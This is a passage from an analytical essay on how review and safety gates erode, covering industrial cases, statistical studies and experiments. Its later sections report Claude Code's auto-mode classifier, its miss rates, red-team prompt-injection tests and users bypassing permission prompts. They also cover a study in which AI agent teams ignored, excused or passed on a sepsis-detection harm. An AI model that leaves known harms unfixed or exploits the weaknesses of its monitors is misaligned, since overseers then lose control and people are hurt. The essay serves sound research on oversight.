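The staged release is probably the most important change, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the fault. The July update crashed computers as soon as Windows sent the sensor a common type of message, so even a brief trial on a few machines would probably have exposed the fault. The same trial could miss a rarer fault, and a longer trial would delay protection for everybody else.

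The main problem was that CrowdStrike staged the release of one kind of update but not another that could do just as much damage. It also relied on an automated review to decide whether to send out each fast update, and nobody had found an error in that review. CrowdStrike said it needed speed to keep up with attackers. Buyers may well prefer a security company that reacts faster than its rivals, but the company's account doesn't show that this influenced the design.

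### Different routes, uneven evidence of pressure

| Case | Main route of erosion | How the weakness arose | Cost or competitive pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 737 MAX certification | Delegated review, and a redesign without a new assessment | An open decision, then many small transfers, then a gap | Documented, including in a record about how to describe MCAS |
| Door plug | Work that never entered the review process | Workers skipped a required record, and known record-keeping problems continued | Documented at the factory in 2018, only inferred for this aircraft |
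| Uber test car | Fewer people and weaker automatic protection | Several decisions, with nobody responsible for their combined effect | Inferred |
| CrowdStrike update | Automated review, and no staged release for one kind of update | A gap in coverage | Inferred, since the stated reason was speed against attackers |

The last column depends partly on who investigated each case. The House committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and looked specifically for the influence of money. The NTSB concentrates on preventing future accidents, and CrowdStrike investigated itself. An inquiry like the House committee's is much more likely to find documents showing commercial pressure, so their absence from the other investigations is only weak evidence that there was no such pressure.

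The three cases differ more in their remedies than in the pressures behind them. Independent reviewers with direct access to the FAA might well have caught the problem with MCAS, because people inside Boeing were already asking the right questions. They would have helped less with the door plug, because nobody had recorded the work they needed to examine. At CrowdStrike, an independent reviewer who trusted the same tests could have approved the same update, while a trial on a few hundred computers could have exposed the fault even if no reviewer suspected one.

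## Statistical studies of deadlines, workload and money

Accident reports cannot show how often the same pressure does no harm. Researchers can estimate this if organisations have made thousands of similar decisions under different amounts of pressure. Most of these studies are not experiments, so the rushed decisions may also have differed from the others in some other way.

### Reviewers with less time

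A 1992 law set deadlines for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. The agency had to act on 90% of applications by the deadline, which was originally 12 months, or six for priority drugs. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study of what happened to drugs submitted under these deadlines.

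"Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before a review deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on a label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

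FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the differences were not statistically significant after correction. Carpenter and colleagues responded with a revised analysis and said the pattern held. With so few withdrawals, reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result.

Later research partly supports the finding. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, of which 71 later had a safety event, such as a withdrawal or a new warning. Drugs approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times as many events as the others. But drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as drugs with longer reviews, so short reviews were not in themselves associated with more events.

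The most likely reason is that reviewers finish straightforward applications early, while difficult ones take all the time available. This is also the main reason to doubt Carpenter's result, because drugs approved near a deadline may have been riskier from the start. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that safety might improve if drug approval depended less on deadlines and more on stable growth in the FDA's resources. That change would help less if the safety problems came from the drugs themselves rather than from rushed reviews.

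Patent examiners provide a better comparison, because researchers can follow the same person as the time allowed changes. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. Each promotion cuts the allotted hours by 10% to 15%, so examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom. Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through these promotions in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality.

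Experience could also explain why examiners grant more patents after a promotion. Written Description's *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched Patent Examiners* (2014) cites earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat finding that more experienced examiners grant more patents. But experience builds gradually, whereas the hours allowed per application drop on the day of a promotion, so a jump in grants at that point suggests that time matters. The comparison is imperfect because a promotion also brings higher pay and, at senior grades, less supervision.

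The law presumes a patent application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse it must grant it. Giving examiners less time therefore leads to more approvals, even if nobody lowers the standard. The same would happen at an AI developer that releases a model unless its testers find a problem. If the testers instead had to show that the model was safe, cutting their time would delay the release or force somebody to waive the requirement openly.

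### Inspectors who can lose customers

New York State licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to test vehicle emissions, and it fixes the price of a test. Many also sell repairs, so they want drivers to come back, and a driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that a station's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage and model and for the area.

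Areas with many stations might differ from others in ways that the adjustments missed, so Bennett and colleagues made two further comparisons. In one, they looked at stations that test only their owner's fleet, such as police cars or utility vans, and so cannot lose customers to competitors. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of stations nearby.

The second comparison was between older and newer cars, which had to meet different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets some of its self-checks, which then show as incomplete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete checks, and newer cars with only one. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. The slightly stricter limit may have removed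 most of the opportunity for leniency, although newer cars also have fewer faults to hide.

Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot prove causation, because businesses choose where to open. They estimate that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over four years, equal to only about 2% of the number of cars that failed. Earlier researchers, mostly studying an older test that was easier to cheat, had estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail were passed fraudulently, so competition seems to have made an existing problem somewhat worse.

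Sweden's rules remove two of the suspected causes of lenient inspections. When Sweden ended a state-controlled monopoly on car inspections in 2010, it barred inspection companies from doing any other business, including repairs, and let them set their own prices. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, still found higher pass rates where there was more competition. The table compares New York with the Swedish figures from an earlier version of their study, in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018). The last row divides the effect of one competitor by the share of cars that fail.

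| | New York | Sweden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests studied | 28 million, 2007–2010 | 22.5 million, 2010–2015 |
| Inspectors may sell repairs | Yes | No |
| Who sets the price | The state | The inspection company |
| Cars that pass | 93% | About 71% |
| Rise in pass rate per extra competitor | 0.09 percentage points | 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points |
| Rise as a share of failures | 1.3% | 1.5% to 3% |

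The two studies define a local competitor differently, so the similarity in the last row may be partly coincidence. The Swedish study has the stronger design because it compares each station with itself as rivals open nearby. It also uses local population to isolate changes in competition that are unrelated to how a station behaves, but this method would give misleading results if growing towns also had newer cars. Pass rates were 2.8 percentage points higher in summer than in winter, a much larger difference than one additional competitor made, so anything that changes which cars come in could distort the result.

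In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) argues from a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction. Still, a private company that tests AI models has much the same incentive to be lenient as a Swedish inspection station if the developer can take its next contract elsewhere.

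### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Managers at listed companies face pressure to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. A company about to fall just short can close the gap by cutting spending or working its staff harder. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, looked for an effect on injuries by comparing companies that met or just beat their forecasts with those that missed them or beat them comfortably. They used reports from individual workplaces to the American safety regulator.

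According to OHS Insider, the data covered 2002 to 2011, and about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at the others, a rate about 12% higher. Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

The comparison group includes companies that did very well, so a busy year is not an obvious explanation. But companies that land just above a forecast may be run differently, for example by managers who push hard on every target. Discretionary spending is also a broad accounting category, so a fall in it does not prove that anyone cut safety training or inspections.

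Attention from analysts can also protect workers. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed. These companies invested more in safety and were more likely to include it in the chief executive's contract. The two findings are compatible, since analysts can ask about safety throughout the year and still create a target that tempts managers to cut safety spending.

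### A checklist that staff completed on paper

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues published a study that followed about 3,700 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist and about 4,000 afterwards. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 100,000 operations from before the province's hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number from afterwards.

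| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The checklist may still have saved some lives there, since the results are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death. But the results rule out a fall anywhere near as large as the near-halving in the first study.

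One possible explanation is that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group, so other improvements at those hospitals could account for part of the change, and staff knew researchers were watching them. But a stronger study also found a large benefit. Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

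Another possibility is that teams treated the checklist as a formality. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but these were self-reports. At a children's hospital in Texas, Shauna Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations for which the hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist due before the first incision. They saw no operation in which the team completed every item. Stephanie Russ and colleagues watched teams in English hospitals and found that they checked about two-thirds of the items on average. In more than 40% of cases a team member was absent, and in more than 70% the team did not pause or focus on the checks.

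The benefit of a surgical checklist may depend on completing all of it. In a Dutch hospital that Wilton van Klei and colleagues studied, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had 56% lower odds of death than patients treated before it was introduced, while patients with partly completed checklists saw no clear benefit. The 56% figure probably overstates the checklist's effect, because teams are more likely to finish it in a calm, planned operation than in an emergency.

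None of these observers worked in Ontario, so nobody has shown that hospitals there ticked the boxes without doing the work. The province also started with a lower death rate, and Urbach and colleagues looked at only the three months before and the three months after each hospital's change. Even so, the Texas records show that a compliance rate of 100% can be almost worthless as evidence that people did the work. An AI developer's record that every code change was reviewed would have the same weakness.

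### Nuclear plants after their sale

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at those that regulated utilities kept. This comparison removes the effects of nationwide trends and of any fixed differences between the two groups. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and on most measures it seemed to improve.

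In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) attributes this to the cost of shutdowns. A working reactor is cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money whenever it stops. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose $960,000 in sales for each day of a shutdown. Better maintenance can therefore increase both profit and safety. A regulated utility could usually pass its costs on to customers, so shutdowns hurt its profits less. Electricity generation also rose at the reactors that were sold, a finding that *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) replicated with more years of data.

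The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it didn't collapse. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) reanalysed unplanned emergency shutdowns, one of Hausman's main measures. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Emergency shutdowns are also an imperfect measure of safety, because an owner reluctant to stop a reactor could reduce the count without making the reactor safer. This objection applies less to Hausman's other measures, which include fires, radiation exposure and serious enforcement actions by the regulator.

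Hausman names several conditions behind the result. The regulator could close an unsafe plant, which gave the owners more reason to prevent problems. The plants were also profitable and expected to keep running, whereas an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. None of the data directly measures the risk of a catastrophe, and owners would not have to pay the full cost of one.

Outside review seems to matter for reactors too. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that reactors with longer reviews before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. Reviewers might spend longer on the worst designs, but that would produce the opposite pattern. However, long reviews may have coincided with other changes, such as stricter construction standards, so the extra review time may not explain the whole difference.

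The nuclear and car inspection cases differ mainly in who is harmed by a missed fault. A reactor's owner loses money within hours when a pump fails, while a garage that passes a dirty car keeps a customer and other people breathe the exhaust. Frontier AI developers face both situations. An unreliable product drives customers away quickly, so competition should encourage developers to test for reliability. A model that helps somebody build a weapon may do its developer no financial harm for years. No AI regulator has a record of shutting down unsafe models, whereas the nuclear regulator could close plants.

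### Applying these methods to a few releases

Unlike accident reports, most of these studies include many decisions that never led to a disaster, so the hindsight objection mostly doesn't apply to them. They also measure the size of the effects, several of which are modest. For example, one more competitor changed the result for only a few in every hundred failing cars. An investigator who found lenient testing after a disaster could easily conclude that competition had caused all of it.

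The same methods would not work on AI releases. Suppose reviewers miss a severe fault in one release out of 500 when they have enough time, and in one out of 250 when they are rushed. To meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 11,700 releases of each kind. A single developer making six releases a year would take nearly 4,000 years to produce them. Even if the rates were 10% and 20%, the study would need about 200 releases of each kind, which would take about 66 years. Combining several developers' records would help, but their models and tests would differ, and both would change long before the study ended.

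Developers do make thousands of smaller decisions between releases, though, as staff approve code changes, read test transcripts and grade model answers. A company could follow the same reviewers through busy and quiet weeks, much as Frakes and Wasserman followed patent examiners, and plant known faults so that it knew which approvals were wrong. The results would apply to rare, severe faults if reviewers miss those for the same reason, such as lack of time. The company would learn little about faults that nobody would recognise even with a month to look.

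## Experiments on the people and systems that do the reviewing

In an experiment, researchers decide who works under which conditions, so there is much less doubt about whether rushed cases were harder to begin with. They can also plant known faults. But experiments are less realistic, because participants usually have little to lose.

### Feeling safer after a near miss

A near miss is an event that avoids disaster largely by luck, such as the several shuttle flights that came back with burned O-rings. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and significantly higher than the one who failed.

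Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided how much risk to take with its wheels. Everyone saw data on wheel failures, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. They felt the risk was lower, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

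Because of this gap between feeling and calculation, a manager could accept that 20 clean releases are weak evidence of safety and still feel safer after the twentieth.

The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. In a hurricane experiment in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people told about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people told nothing or told about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Those told about the harmless near miss had become more optimistic, but their general appetite for risk was no greater.

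These experiments support one part of Vaughan's theory, that surviving a hazard makes it feel more acceptable. But they involve individuals making a few decisions, whereas a shuttle flight went through years of meetings in which other engineers could object.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for targets in a simulation of airport baggage screening, and varied how often a target appeared. Searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

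At those rates, someone who checks 10,000 images would miss 350 of 5,000 targets when targets are common, and 30 of 100 when they are rare. Total misses fall, so the check may seem to be working better, even though each target is about four times as likely to get through.

Habit may partly explain the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly, a bias that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes. But haste does not seem to fully explain the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls it "particularly stubborn" and notes that researchers have also found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

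*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues later tried for reducing these misses. Making people answer more slowly and having two people search together did not help. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms, so it may have made people more willing to say "yes" without making them much better at telling a target from a harmless object.

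A check can also work well overall but fail on a rare kind of fault. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty of the kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. Similarly, an AI tester could have a good record of finding frequent, minor problems and still be likely to miss a model's one attempt at sabotage.

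The exact rates probably won't carry over to code review, because spotting a knife in an image is mostly perceptual, whereas a code reviewer has to work out what a change does. It's plausible that code reviewers also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything serious, but these experiments did not test that.

### Relying on a machine that is usually right

Many organisations have a person watch an automated check. In a typical laboratory version of this job, a participant flies a simulated aircraft by hand while software monitors the engines, and researchers count how often the participant catches a fault that the software missed.

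In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that people monitor automation poorly when several tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not cure it. When an automated aid gives imperfect advice, people also overlook problems it does not point out and follow its advice when it is wrong.

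People can get worse at monitoring automation as it becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which summarises later work, reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it cites, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people doing the job by hand.

Newer experiments also examine task difficulty. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes with and without automated help. They asked for more help when the task was hard, and it influenced them more. This is a problem if the automation also makes more mistakes on hard cases. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a pair of experiments on steering ships away from each other, used a simulated adviser that made more mistakes on hard cases because real systems seemed likely to do the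 same.

*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review of the medical evidence, reports that incorrect AI prompts in radiology and pathology have raised doctors' false-positive rates and led them to reverse correct diagnoses. The review also argues that a language model's fluent explanation makes doctors less likely to think of an alternative.

An invented example of a two-layer review shows how much this matters. Suppose an automated check catches 80% of faults, and a person working alone catches 50%. If their misses were independent, together they would miss 10%. If the person relies on the software and catches only 20% of what it lets through, they miss 16%, which is worse than planned but still far better than the person alone. But if the software caught only 30% of faults, the same loss of attention would leave 56% undetected, more than the 50% the person would miss without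 the software.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic ran a large test of human and automated review on Claude Code, its programming tool, which uses a Claude model to write code and run commands on the user's computer. Claude Code has traditionally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, so each prompt is a small review. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a classifier makes most of these decisions.

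The classifier is an AI model that reads the user's messages and Claude's proposed action but not Claude's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results of the test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, since only the text had changed.

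Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures follow from its totals:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5% of those it missed, so the two checks seem to have missed some of the same dangerous commands. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the classifier still let 11% through.

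Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve many similar, mostly harmless requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless the vendor chose the timing at random, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to get the later dangerous commands.

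Fatigue during the session also cannot explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of clicking "approve", failed to understand the commands, or not cared what happened to a test environment.

### How users weakened the gate themselves

Anthropic's usage data is a rare case of someone measuring the erosion of review as it happened. Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Yet users reject 39% of the plans that Claude asks them to approve, so they do push back in some reviews. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how carefully users check for danger, since they may reject a plan because they dislike it.

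Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts:

- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- Some of these rules were extremely broad. Anthropic counted 5% that allowed any command at all, and another 43% that allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing.
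- 62% of users had turned off the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

A programmer who is tired of approving harmless Python scripts can quickly create a rule that approves every Python script, including one that deletes the programmer's files. The approval prompt still appears for other commands, so the safeguard seems to be in place.

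Some of these choices were probably sensible, since a user who runs Claude Code inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, has less need for prompts. The data doesn't separate those users from people who removed the checks on a machine full of valuable files. But it shows how quickly people find a way around checks that constantly interrupt them, much as Hollnagel would expect.

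### How much the permission study can support

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits from fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more code changes. It also designed the classifier to block dangerous actions and then tested it on "clearly dangerous" commands, which favours the classifier.

The study did not measure false alarms either, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* fills part of this gap. In 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an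 independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate, partly because the classifier did not check file edits.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as damage to a live database. These sessions involved real work with real consequences, unlike those in the paid study. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

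Two outside firms tested the classifier at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in the material it read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without any checks, so the hijacking test is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds.

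The paid testers worked on code that was not theirs and had nothing to lose if it broke. People protecting their own projects would probably be more careful, but to match the classifier they would have to be more than six times as likely as the testers to stop a dangerous command. That seems too much to expect from anyone answering dozens of prompts a day.

The more important limit is that Anthropic compared the classifier with people who were clicking through a stream of routine requests. The classifier beat them, but the study does not show that it would beat an engineer who knows the system, receives a few consequential questions and has time to think about each. Anthropic had described switching to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

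### AI teams in which nobody checks the whole

AI reviewers can neglect a check that they regard as somebody else's job, even if they don't tire over a session. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight coder agents did one part each.

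One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. Staying within budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases.

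Teams generally gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two weaker models. In a task that involved recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that behaves well on one task will behave well on another.

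Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the transcripts to find out what had gone wrong. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program or discover that it was missing sepsis cases, and those that did discover the problem were less likely to try to fix it. Some ignored it, made excuses for it or left it to another agent. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It resembles Hollnagel's "will be checked by someone else" and Uber's test-car programme, where no one was in charge of overall safety.

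The researchers tried adding reviewers in several ways, but none reliably closed the gap. They gave each coder its own reviewer, had coders review each other, and had the manager review everything. No coder could finish its part until a reviewer approved it. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

Two other changes worked better. In one, a single coder became the "safety lead", responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a document setting out the system's safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table gives the average results for the sepsis task. The last column estimates how much of each improvement came from agents testing the program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

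| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Share explained by testing, discovery and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 percentage points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The document seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It probably made each agent more cautious about its own part, but it did not lead agents to test more. This difference may be why combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although with Opus 4.6 it left a gap of 8 points on the news task.

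The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedies. The researchers chose which teams had a safety lead but not which teams tested their program, so something else could have caused both the testing and the better result. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgement even though it had to quote evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

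All the models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work, and the conflict between safety and cost was artificial. Staying within an assigned job can also be good behaviour, since an agent that changes other agents' work without permission creates risks. The safety lead avoided this problem because it had explicit authority to intervene.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested a version of this role on teams writing consulting proposals, some for clients with ethically dubious requests such as getting around sanctions. They put an "ethics lead" outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on this task, these teams' proposals scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

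## Records of code review in software companies

Code review leaves better records than any other gate. Most companies keep their software on a hosting service such as GitHub, where a programmer proposes a change as a "pull request", which contains the altered lines and a description of them. The service logs who commented, who approved the change and when it was merged into the shared code. Researchers can therefore study hundreds of thousands of real reviews by people with a stake in the result, which was not possible in Anthropic's permission-prompt study. But the logs do not show how carefully anyone read the code.

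### From inspection meetings to "looks good to me"

Michael Fagan of IBM published the method of formal inspection in 1976. A small team read the code in advance, then went through it together with a trained moderator, who recorded each defect and later checked that the author had fixed it. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes how lighter reviews, by email or in purpose-built tools, replaced the checklists and meetings of formal inspection. Open-source projects switched first because their contributors were scattered around the world, and companies followed.

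Code review for Google's Chrome browser is typical. A developer submits a change and invites reviewers, who either suggest improvements or reply "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". The developer revises the change until the reviewers are satisfied, and then it merges. In 2018 Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues reported that most changes at Google were small, had one reviewer and drew no comments other than the approval. Approval without comment was therefore normal at a well-run company long before AI wrote much code.

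A modern reviewer can still stop a change, but usually has no checklist, reserved time or second reader. Krutauz and colleagues cite studies finding that reviewers now focus less on finding defects early and more on discussing problems and sharing knowledge. Jacek Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in 2015 that only about 15% of review comments pointed to a possible defect.

When companies gave up review meetings, they gained speed and coverage. Chrome's developers must get a review for every change, which would be impractical if every review needed a meeting. The meetings may not have been worth much anyway, since Lawrence Votta found in 1993 that they turned up few faults that participants had missed while reading alone.

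### Does more review mean fewer defects?

In 2014 Shane McIntosh and colleagues examined three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. For each component they measured review coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (which includes how much the reviewers discussed). They then counted the defects reported after release. *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises the result as showing that poorly reviewed code turned out worse. McIntosh and colleagues estimated that low coverage could add up to two defects to a component, and low participation up to five.

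According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), files that later proved defective had fewer reviewers, who also read the code faster. Defects were more likely when reviewers had less experience or did not know the project well.

Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk studied speed more directly in 2009, using records from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own work. Those who read no more than 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects in their code. Slower reading was associated with a higher catch rate even after Kemerer and Paulk adjusted for the programmers' ability. A course exercise is very different from work in a busy office, but the total number of defects is known, at least approximately, and company records lack that figure.

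The evidence from company records is weaker. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the 2014 analysis using McIntosh's own data on Qt, then applied the same method to Chrome. The apparent effect of review changed from one release to the next and depended heavily on which other measures they included. For one release of Qt, the model accounted for 62% of the variation in defects between components with the review measures and 61% without them. A component's size and past defects predicted its later defects much better than the review measures did. McIntosh discussed the results with them and agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than the traditional ones.

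Krutauz and colleagues also found a likely reason for the original result. Changes without any discussion tended to be in files that already had a history of defects, and such files go on to have more. A project could therefore show a strong association between silent approval and defects even if the lack of discussion caused no defects.

This doesn't show that companies can drop code review. Chrome required a review of every change, so its data can be used to compare thorough reviews with cursory ones but provides almost no evidence about the effect of having none. Poor reviews may also have caused some of the past defects, in which case adjusting for those defects would hide some of the benefit of review. And as with the surgical checklist, the records may be a poor measure of how well people did the work.

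### More changes than people can read

AI tools have since made code much easier to write. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affected reviews at a mid-sized business software company, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. Ten months later, the number had roughly doubled.

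The company's total volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews went from about 19% of changes to 84%. Applying the human review shares to the growth in volume gives these approximate counts:

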